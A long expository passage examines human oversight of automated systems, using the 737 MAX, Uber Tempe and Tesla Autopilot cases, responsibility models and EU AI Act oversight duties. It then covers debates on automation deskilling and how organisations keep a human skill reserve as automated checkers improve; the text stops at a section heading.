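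On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Denpasar with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots countered the first movement within two or three seconds, much as Boeing had assumed. But it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to work out that they should cut power to the electric trim. They then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active.

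This crew had some advantages. An engineer had told the captain that the sensor was new, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. But after landing, the captain did not report the stick shaker or the use of the cut-out switches, so the next crew learned very little from the rescue.

The next morning, other pilots took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept correcting it while the first officer looked for the right checklist and answered air traffic control, which gave them eight changes of heading. Near the end, the captain handed over the controls without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the force on the column passed 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

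The pilots could not have read about MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the flight manual and the FAA had agreed. A false activation also didn't look much like the fault they had trained for, in which the tail moves continuously. MCAS moved it, stopped, and moved it again. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts a nose-down movement, but Boeing had designed MCAS to disable this function while it was operating.

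After the crash, the FAA told pilots to use the cut-out switches if a bad sensor caused this behaviour, and to leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX discussed the switches soon after MCAS first activated, and apparently used them. But the tail was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About half a minute before impact, the switches seem to have been on again. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people died. The NTSB took this account from a preliminary report, so it does not establish why the crew acted as they did, but it shows that knowing which switches to use was not enough to save the plane.

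Automation was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash, and the final report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Mechanics had fitted the misaligned sensor, and the KNKT could not confirm that they had tested it properly. An engineer offered photographs as proof, but they came from a different aircraft. The airline had previously flown the plane that crashed with an unresolved speed and altitude fault, and the crew on the fatal flight coordinated badly.

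Even so, the pilots on all three flights, including the crew that survived, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the software.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car did something wrong.

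The National Transportation Safety Board described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software could not classify anyone outside a crossing as a pedestrian.

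The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The warning reached Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for anyone to react.

Unlike the pilots, Vasquez did not have to diagnose anything. A driver watching the road could have seen Herzberg, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was playing a television programme, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing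 causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross the road away from a crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of test cars.

A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, removing the person most likely to notice a colleague looking at a phone. Companies had long had reason to expect that some operators' attention would wander, based on experiments in which people watched reliable machines. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and charged Vasquez the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

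### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complicated automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Air France 447 was one of her main examples. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the term to people whom designers keep in a system for unexpected events that those people may be unable to handle.

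Elish's idea explains some outcomes better than others. Arizona prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person in the car, as Elish would predict, but she had more control than the idea implies and was plainly neglecting her job. Operators also do not always end up with the blame. In the Air France case, the appeal court rejected the companies' attempt to blame the pilots. Boeing also paid heavily. Elish's argument still needs a way to distinguish an operator who had too little control from one who had enough and didn't use it.

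Martin and colleagues set two conditions for carrying responsibility, the ability to master the situation and the authority to act. Their example was the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The official explanation was human failure, but they objected that the ship's instruments had become too complex for the people in charge to cope with under stress. Those officers had the authority they needed but, on this view, lacked the means to understand what they were seeing.

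The recent accidents suggest adding time as a third condition.

| | Knowledge and skill | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France copilots | No high-altitude training in the procedure | Full control | Under a minute to prevent the stall |
| Lion Air crew, fatal flight | MCAS missing from manuals and training | Could override MCAS, but it activated again unless they cut the power | About six minutes of repeated activations |
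| Tempe operator | Ordinary driving skill | Full control | Several seconds, if watching the road |

The Air France copilots did not meet the test because they lacked training and time, although nobody had restricted their authority. The Lion Air crew had several minutes, but Boeing and the FAA had withheld the knowledge they needed to use that time. Vasquez met all three conditions at the moment of the crash, so it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible, but this does not excuse Uber, which chose to depend on one person's unbroken attention.

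Martin and colleagues applied the same conditions to engineers, who lacked training in human questions and often had no power to change a project's limits or decide where a company sold the product. Blaming an individual designer instead of a pilot may therefore repeat the mistake. The conditions suggest holding responsible whoever could have changed the training, the staffing or the number of sensors, usually a company or a regulator.

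### Measuring the human share

Courts and investigators judge responsibility case by case, but Douer and Meyer wanted a number that designers could calculate in advance. They separate role responsibility, which is the set of duties an operator must answer for, from causal responsibility, which is how much the operator influences what happens. An operator can have a great deal of role responsibility but hardly any causal responsibility.

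In the simplest case, a machine gives advice, Y, and a person makes the final decision, Z. The human share of causal responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. H(Z) is how uncertain an observer would be about the decision without knowing the machine's advice, and H(Z | Y) is how uncertain the observer would still be after seeing the advice. The human share is 0 if the observer can always predict the decision from the advice, and 1 if the advice doesn't help predict it at all.

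In an invented example, the refinery computer advises a shutdown in half of all alarms, and the operator follows its advice, whatever it is, 90 per cent of the time. An observer has one bit of uncertainty about the decision before seeing the advice and 0.47 bits after, so the operator's share is 47 per cent. If the operator follows the advice 99 per cent of the time, the share falls to 8 per cent, even though the operator still has the final say over every shutdown.

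Douer and Meyer analysed a weapon system that labels objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. They assumed a rational operator who knows how accurate the system is and has some independent information. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent. If it is three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a rational operator would nearly always follow its advice. It makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it.

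The operator's share can rise again if their priorities differ from those set for the machine. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if, for example, the operator is far more reluctant to risk hitting a civilian. People with different priorities may therefore still have real influence over a superior machine.

Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful human control. The formula supports this conclusion well, but it would be a poor way to divide blame after an accident. It averages over many decisions and does not account for time, which the Air France copilots lacked. It also measures the operator's influence rather than good judgement, so an operator who ignored the computer and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. It assigns the rest of the responsibility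 to "the machine", which cannot pay damages, so somebody still has to divide that share among the designer, the owner and the regulator.

### How a jury divided the blame

American juries sometimes have to divide responsibility without a formula. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

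Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Lawyers for the victims replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

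The jury set compensation at 129 million dollars, and Tesla's third came to about 43 million. The jury also awarded 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about 243 million. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. The company had already said it would appeal.

By the three conditions, this case looks a lot like Tempe. McGee knew how to drive, had full control and could have seen the end of the road if he had been looking. The jury still held the company partly responsible for what it had led him to expect. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the split of fault depended on this driver and this evidence. But it shows that a court can find an operator mostly at fault and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible, which Arizona's prosecutors did not manage to do.

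### Oversight duties in the European Union

The European Union has tried to settle some of these questions before anything goes wrong. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess credit. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety rules.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by face or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

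Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Martin and colleagues asked for almost exactly this in 1990. Both articles place duties on companies and public bodies rather than on the individual overseer, who would otherwise be the obvious person to blame when the system fails.

Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of cases per person. A company could hire a well-trained reviewer with full power to reject the computer's recommendations, then give that reviewer 400 applications a day. Regulators and courts will probably have to decide whether such oversight counts as "effective".

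The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most uses, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

### Does human oversight excuse flawed systems?

Ben Green thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require this oversight, for example in courts and welfare offices. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what any of these policies ask. People tend to defer to the algorithm, and when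 they override it, they often make the decision worse.

He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government agency may want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate or too controversial to run alone. By adding a human reviewer, it can present the algorithm as safe without fixing it. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer who approved the decision, so the person who helped make the system acceptable can also become its crumple zone.

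The 737 MAX case supports his argument, though it does not involve a government algorithm. When Boeing classified the hazard, it counted on pilots to respond, and that classification allowed it to use a single sensor. In the Air France case, the BEA found that regulators had classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major" partly on assumptions about crew behaviour that the accident did not bear out. In both cases, confidence in the operator helped to justify a weaker design.

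Green's review is weaker evidence that oversight must fail. He compared what policies require with research on how people use algorithms, much of it from experiments in which the participants had little training and no reason to know when the algorithm was wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can be effective if the person has enough power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, enough self-control and the right intentions. Few of the people in Green's examples had all four.

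The Lion Air crew from Denpasar had a little knowledge of the sensor, an extra person watching, switches that could disable the software and enough height to survive 3 minutes and 40 seconds of confusion. It would be unwise to rely on one lucky crew, but their flight shows that a few ordinary resources can make a rescue possible. Competence also fades, so an organisation may have to renew it, which is one reason some rules require recent practice.

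Margondai, Rader and colleagues argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that people should do more oversight as AI overtakes experts at well-defined tasks, concentrating on specifying the work and verifying the results. They also report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that the shift towards oversight shows up in experiments but barely in workplace data. Their proposal therefore needs the conditions that Green thinks organisations seldom provide.

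Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB similarly recommended that the FAA develop reliable ways to test assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and then require manufacturers to use them. In 2002, the FAA and industry had already reported in a joint study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

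A fair test would use ordinary operators who don't know which fault is coming, and include every alarm the fault would set off. Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms. If typical crews could not handle the fault in time, the manufacturer would have to add a sensor, change the software or train the crews, and could no longer count on the crews' response in its safety case. A reviewer of job applications could be tested the same way, with a few wrong recommendations hidden in a realistic pile of cases.

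## Does automation make jobs less skilled or more skilled?

By deskilling, sociologists usually mean that a job comes to require less skill, not that the people doing it have lost skills. Many of them have blamed automation for it. Bainbridge argued nearly the opposite, that covering for a machine can take more skill than doing the whole job by hand.

Automation can make a refinery operator's job both less skilled and more skilled. On a quiet shift, the operator watches a screen and acknowledges alarms, which a new recruit could learn fairly quickly. When a sensor fails and a temperature starts to rise, the operator has to diagnose the fault and take over. The job therefore takes less skill than before automation in an average hour, but at least as much in the worst hour. A manager who sets pay and training by the average hour will think the job has become easier, which is true of nearly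 every shift but not of those when the operator has to take over.

Skill also moves between occupations. The operators may need to know less about setpoints once the computer chooses them, but somebody has to program and repair the computer. Researchers may therefore find deskilling if they look only at the operators, but not if they also count the programmers and technicians.

### The case for deskilling

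In 1958, when many managers assumed that automation raised skill requirements, James Bright of Harvard Business School asked whether it did. He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from the bare hand to a machine that anticipates what is needed and adjusts itself. In the factories he studied, operators needed more skill as they moved from hand tools to powered tools that they still guided. Once machines controlled their own movements, operators needed less dexterity and eventually less knowledge and judgement. Bright accepted that some maintenance work became harder, but concluded that automation often reduced the skill operators needed.

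Bright split work into separate contributions, such as effort, dexterity and responsibility. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, object that researchers who did this had no way of weighting the parts, so they could not say whether a job had become more skilled overall. Bright's curve also describes normal operation, when an operator at the top of his scale, the kind Bainbridge worried about, has almost nothing to do.

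In 1974 Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, offered an explanation for Bright's findings. He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, had wanted managers to collect what workers knew about their jobs and then tell each worker exactly what to do. Separating the two saves money, because an employer who splits up a skilled job needs to pay skilled wages only for the difficult part. It also gives managers more control, because workers who no longer understand the whole job find it harder to dispute how long it should take. A programmed machine can take the separation further, because the instructions go to the machine instead of the worker.

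Braverman explains why a company might choose to deskill a job even when a more skilled arrangement would work just as well. But he assumes that complex work and freedom to make decisions disappear together. Adler and Borys point out that supporters of his argument asserted this link without testing it. Some of those supporters also accept that other workers, such as technicians, may gain skill while operators lose it.

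In the late 1940s, engineers had two methods of automating machine tools, and the historian David Noble thought they could have chosen either. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements to repeat them, so the method depended on the machinist's skill. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape, which moved much of the planning away from the machinist. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor.

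The choice of numerical control over recording a machinist's movements also had a technical reason. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, and a machinist who could not cut such a part by hand could not have made a useful recording. Noble's argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary parts. Even there, numerical control still needed machinists, because castings varied and tools wore down, and somebody had to notice when the machine was about to ruin a part.

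### The case for upgrading

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, studied pulp and paper mills where computers had moved operators from the machinery into control rooms. Operators who had judged pulp by its look, feel and smell now had to work out its condition from numbers on a screen. In 1988 she described this as a change from physical skill to "intellective" skill, the ability to understand a process in theory and reason about it from data.

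Zuboff noticed that a computer that runs a process also produces a lot of information about it. If a company gives this information to operators and teaches them to use it, they can understand the plant better than before. She thought this could improve jobs at every level, but only if managers were willing to share knowledge that had supported their own authority, and Braverman would have expected them to refuse.

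Paul Adler, who studied the management of technology at Stanford, was more optimistic about the long run. He argued that skill requirements under capitalism tend to rise, and that even Marx, whom Braverman followed, could be read this way. In this view, new machines destroy craft skills but require even more conceptual understanding in their place.

Adler and Borys used 1980 census data on 20.3 million employees in American manufacturing to test how mechanisation relates to skill. They measured mechanisation by the value of equipment per worker in each industry, and took the skills in each occupation from government ratings. Jobs in the more mechanised industries required more of some skills and less of others. To add these differences up, they estimated how much employers paid for each kind of skill, after allowing for other influences on wages, and found that jobs in the more mechanised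 industries required slightly more skill overall.

Pay is a debatable measure of skill because it also reflects workers' bargaining power, and statistical controls may not fully remove that effect. The study also compared industries at one point in time and did not follow jobs as companies mechanised them. An earlier survey tried to track such changes among 228 American workers who stayed in the same job while their machines changed, and found that both skill and influence increased. But Adler and Borys note that a company may be more likely to replace a worker when a new machine makes the job easier. If so, the survey would over-represent jobs that had become harder.

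### Which tasks does the machine take?

A small average change can hide large changes in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American office jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
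| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both had plenty of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost mostly the easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost routine tasks that were among their harder ones, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. Their remaining work was largely counting, weighing and shelving, which far more people could do.

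In an invented example, a job consists of four tasks that require expertise of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on some scale, and everyone in the job must be able to do all of them. A machine then takes over one task. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) use the same proportion, a quarter of tasks, to set out the predictions of Autor and Thompson's theory, which are in the last two rows of the table.

| | Machine takes the easiest task | Machine takes the hardest task |
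|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of remaining tasks (5 before) | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise needed to do the whole job (8 before) | 8 | 6 |
| Pay | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Number of jobs | Stays level or falls | Rises |

The full model ranks tasks from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do a task ranked *t* only if *e* ≥ *t*, and machines can do every ranked task up to some level *I*. Every job also includes generic tasks that machines can't do but any worker can. If a job's hardest task is ranked *h*, only workers with expertise of at least *h* can enter the job while *I* is below *h*. Once *I* reaches *h*, anybody can do the remaining tasks. People in a skilled job may therefore earn more for years while machines take over their easier tasks, then face many new competitors when machines can do the hardest one. Bright's curve also rose and then fell as machines improved, but it described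 skill rather than pay.

The theory explains pay better than it explains the loss of bookkeeping jobs. In the table, a worker who could do all four tasks can still do the three left after the easiest is removed, so nobody has become unqualified. Autor and Thompson reason that fewer people are suited to work that requires more expertise. They also acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. That explanation seems at least as likely for bookkeepers.

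To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise required in 303 occupations. They took official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and scored the words by how rare and specialised they were. They assumed that somebody writing for the general public uses a word like "conduit" only when it is hard to avoid. The score alone accounts for about a third of the differences in average pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018. It works badly for executives, because the descriptions of their tasks use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

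When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent relative to other occupations. A rise of only a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent fewer jobs, if the number of tasks stayed the same. Separately, occupations tended to grow when they gained tasks and shrink when they lost them.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also tried to isolate the effect of automation. About two thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine. For each occupation, they calculated how the expertise it required would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, and used the result to predict later changes. Pay fell in the occupations they expected to lose expertise and rose in those they expected to gain it.

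The same test predicted changes in employment only after the researchers removed four occupations, including telephone operators, whose numbers had collapsed. They removed them because the model assumes that some work always remains for people. But the exclusion is awkward in a study of automation, since machines had almost eliminated these jobs.

Autor and Thompson found that, across the American economy, changes in tasks raised the required expertise in 10 of 12 broad groups of occupations, but on average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Required expertise rose most in clerical work and fell in cleaning and protective services, where it was already low. Adler and Borys, using a different method and much older data, had also found only a slight rise.

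### Who deals with the unexpected?

Two companies can install the same machine and divide the remaining work differently. In a polarised organisation, a few experts handle disruptions and plan production, while other workers do simple tasks with little room for decisions. In a distributed organisation, all staff are qualified to deal with the unexpected, and they decide among themselves who does what as the situation changes. The German sociologist Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Industry 4.0*, calls this a "swarm organisation".

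If a refinery sensor fails at three in the morning, an operator in a polarised organisation calls an expert, who may understand the process very well but hasn't been following it that night and may be at home. In a distributed organisation, the operator can start the diagnosis immediately, but the company has to train everyone for events that most of them will rarely see. Polarised organisation is therefore easier to defend where a process can safely wait than where a fault can become dangerous within minutes.

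Hirsch-Kreinsen and his colleagues studied about 23 German companies, most of them small or medium-sized, and found clear polarisation in automated logistics. Companies created more complex jobs for the managers and supervisors who ran the new systems, but kept low-paid workers on simple packing and assembly because they cost less than automating those tasks. The evidence that jobs were becoming more skilled in general was weaker, since much of it consisted of predictions by managers and other experts. Hirsch-Kreinsen nevertheless rejects the idea that technology determines how skilled jobs become. The same kind of digital system can give workers strict instructions or help them make their own decisions.

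*The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2026) explains why more companies don't choose to develop their workers' skills. The economic benefits take a long time to appear, while the costs and risks come early and are hard to estimate. Small firms in particular may be unable to bear them. Many companies concentrate on the technology and rely on employees to adapt informally. Some low-skilled logistics workers also prefer predictable routines, so managers are not the only people who resist the change.

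Digital technology is probably not the only cause of polarisation either. *Digitalization and polarization*, a review of German research, concludes that society had been polarising for decades and would probably continue without further digitalisation, although faster digitalisation could make the polarisation worse.

### Skill that the job description leaves out

Companies that rely on people to adapt informally may not know how much skill they are using. *Of chips and men* (Blanc-Brude and Défélix, 2024) describes a microelectronics plant where this seems to have happened. Making a chip there can take several weeks and up to 600 steps. Since the 2000s the plant has automated more and more of the work, including the transport and loading of batches, and software helps decide which batch goes where. Blanc-Brude and Défélix observed 33 operators on day and night shifts in early 2021, then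 conducted 33 interviews.

In the automated workshop, the researchers found people hurrying to sort out blocked batches, idle equipment and alarms. Operators complained that many alarms were false. To tell which ones mattered, they compared information from several computer systems and asked colleagues in other workshops. Each blocked batch had its own contact person, so operators had to know whom to ask. Older workers remembered stable teams, but people now formed small groups to solve a problem and then disbanded.

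Operators said that dealing with such disruptions took about two thirds of their work, while managers put it at 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody timed the work, so the true share is uncertain, and people who feel overlooked may overestimate the part that others don't see. But a gap this large suggests that managers and operators had very different ideas of what the job was.

The written job description was closer to the managers' view. It required operators to follow the rules of full automation and carry out manual operations only with permission. It left out finding the right person to ask and choosing between several sources of information in real time, but the researchers saw operators do both. Managers assessed operators mainly on how many wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) they produced and whether they followed the process. Operators spent much of their time exercising judgement,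 even though the description reduced their job to watching the system and following rules.

One plant cannot show how common such gaps are, but this case raises a problem for the large American studies, because Adler and Borys, like Autor and Thompson, measured skill from official descriptions of occupations. Government analysts compiled those descriptions, partly by visiting workplaces, so the descriptions may be more accurate than a company's own. But if they also leave out the handling of disruptions, the studies will understate how much skill automation adds.

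Managers at the chip plant planned to move some operators into a remote control room, where they would specialise in tracking anomalies with a new computer tool. The move could make the hidden skill more visible by making disruption handling an official job. It could also make the plant more polarised and separate these operators from the colleagues they relied on for information. Only a small minority of operators supported the plan, and one said, "If we are away from the site, we are of no use."

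### Where new experts come from

Autor and Thompson's model treats each worker's expertise as fixed, which is a reasonable simplification for comparing occupations but leaves out how people become experts. Beginners often learn by doing easy tasks. A junior bookkeeper who reconciles bank statements learns what ordinary accounts look like, and can later recognise a strange one. If software does the reconciling, the experienced bookkeeper has more time for difficult problems and may earn more, but the junior loses a way to prepare for them.

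AI could make this problem more common, because it can do many of the tasks that companies traditionally gave to junior staff. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less when they had an AI assistant, so keeping junior posts may not be enough if AI does the work that used to teach people the job. An employer saves money immediately by hiring fewer junior staff, but a shortage of experts might take years to appear and could affect a different employer.

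Automating the hardest task creates a different problem. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson on taxi drivers, who once needed detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation took over that part of the job, so many more people could become drivers, and pay fell. He expects automation to open other professions in the same way, which would benefit people who could not have entered them before. But a new driver who always follows the navigation may work for years without learning the streets, and will then struggle to find the way when it fails.

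## How much human skill must be kept in reserve, and how?

A refinery or an airline needs people who can already do the work without the machine, because it cannot wait when the machine fails, unlike a driver who has always followed satellite navigation and can pull over to ask the way. This ability is the organisation's skill reserve. Routine work used to maintain it at no extra cost. Once a machine does that work, managers have to decide how much of the reserve to keep, then arrange and pay for the practice.

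### Practising by hand and in simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the refinery, an operator might switch off the computer for half an hour in a twelve-hour shift and hold temperature 703 on target. The company would lose about 4 per cent of the computer's working time and run a small risk of an upset. The operator would keep a feel for how far and how fast to move the controls and would know how the plant was behaving that day, which no training course can teach.

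She expected some managers to find this suggestion laughable, and said that those who did must provide simulator practice instead. The simulator need not be expensive, since a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Simple pictures are enough for learning to recognise faults that are visible once the readings have settled, provided it is safe to wait that long. If operators must learn to spot a fault from the way readings change, they need a simulator that shows those changes. Learning fast, accurate reactions requires a simulator that closely imitates the real plant.

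Operators who practise a standard response until it takes almost no thought can stabilise the plant quickly, which gives them time to diagnose the fault. Pilots who lose their speed readings, for example, can set a safe pitch and thrust before working out which instrument is wrong. Bainbridge thought this approach required frequent practice, and enough understanding of failures to be sure that the responses covered every kind. If a failure requires more actions than an operator has time for, the machine has to take some of them.

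Operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has predicted, and engineers may not know how a plant would behave even in a fault that they have predicted but never seen. Bainbridge therefore wanted trainers to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. At the refinery, a trainer could make a simulated sensor read several degrees low without telling the trainee, who would have to notice that the reading conflicted with other instruments and work out which was wrong. The trainee may never meet this fault, but gets some practice in diagnosing an unfamiliar one.

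Airline pilots often know in training which emergency is coming. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes a NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in training and in less predictable conditions. The researchers found that what pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure practises handling the failure but not recognising it.

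Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training. The budget for that training is hard to defend, because the more reliable the system is, the less often managers see operators use their training.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Managers might let a reserve shrink even if they understood all this. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a mathematical model to explain why in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). They imagine a team that maintains important software. An automated checker examines each change for errors, and people review the changes too. Then the checker breaks down, or the software changes in a way that it cannot analyse, and the reviewers have to find the errors alone.

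A good measure of their ability must count more than the errors they catch, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch them all. Psychologists therefore compare the hit rate, the share of faulty changes that a reviewer rejects, with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes that the same reviewer rejects:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and −1.645 for 5 per cent. Somebody who guesses has a d′ of 0. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of faulty changes but rejects 30 per cent of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.8. A colleague who catches 80 per cent but rejects just 5 per cent of sound ones scores about 2.5, and is better at distinguishing faulty changes from sound ones.

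Gan and Gan assume that different sources of evidence simply add up if we square d′:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people could detect without special training. With a baseline of 0.25, skill of 2.46 and no checker, d′² is 2.71 and d′ is 1.645, so reviewers who reject 5 per cent of sound changes catch half of the faulty ones. A checker that adds 6.25 raises d′² to 8.96, and reviewers catch 91 per cent of faulty changes at the same rejection rate.

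Extra skill helps less when the checker is already good. The formula gives these results for reviewers with skill of 2.46 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| Checker | Faulty changes caught | Extra caught per 100 if skill rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not working | 50.0% | 11.1 |
| Weak (2.25) | 72.0% | 6.7 |
| Medium (6.25) | 91.1% | 2.3 |
| Strong (16) | 99.6% | 0.1 |

With the strong checker, extra training helps people catch almost no additional errors on a normal day. It would still help them catch 11 more errors per hundred during a breakdown, but a manager who expects few breakdowns gives that benefit little weight, and so saves money by training people less.

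Gan and Gan then simulated three organisations that differed only in their checkers. In each period people lost 15 per cent of their skill, and the checker was unavailable a fifth of the time on average. The organisations could maintain skill by training people or leaving them some routine work for practice. The table shows what happened when the checker failed after a long period without trouble.

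| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while checker works | Caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker caught 99.3 per cent of errors on a normal day, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first failed. People with no special training would have caught about 13 per cent. Detection then recovered fairly quickly because the organisation started retraining people at once.

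The managers in this simulation knew that skill fades, and their organisations paid for all the harm from the errors they missed. Over the whole simulation, the strong checker was still the best. The organisation that used it missed 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. During breakdowns, however, the organisation with the strong checker missed 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker.

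All these figures depend on numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they show how a reserve could collapse, not how often it does. The argument also holds only if human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and improving them could be a reason to train people more. Even within the model, improving a weak checker can make skill more valuable if reviewers must keep false alarms below about 2.3 per cent.

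The real danger could also be greater than in the model. Gan and Gan assume that people know when the checker has failed and that errors are no more common at those times, but one bad update might both disable the checker and introduce errors. They also leave out situation awareness, so the reviewers in their model lack practice but don't need time to catch up on what has been happening. The studies of pilots and colonoscopies found weaker unaided performance, which is consistent with the model, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that those studies do not isolate the cause assumed in the model.

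### How large must the reserve be?

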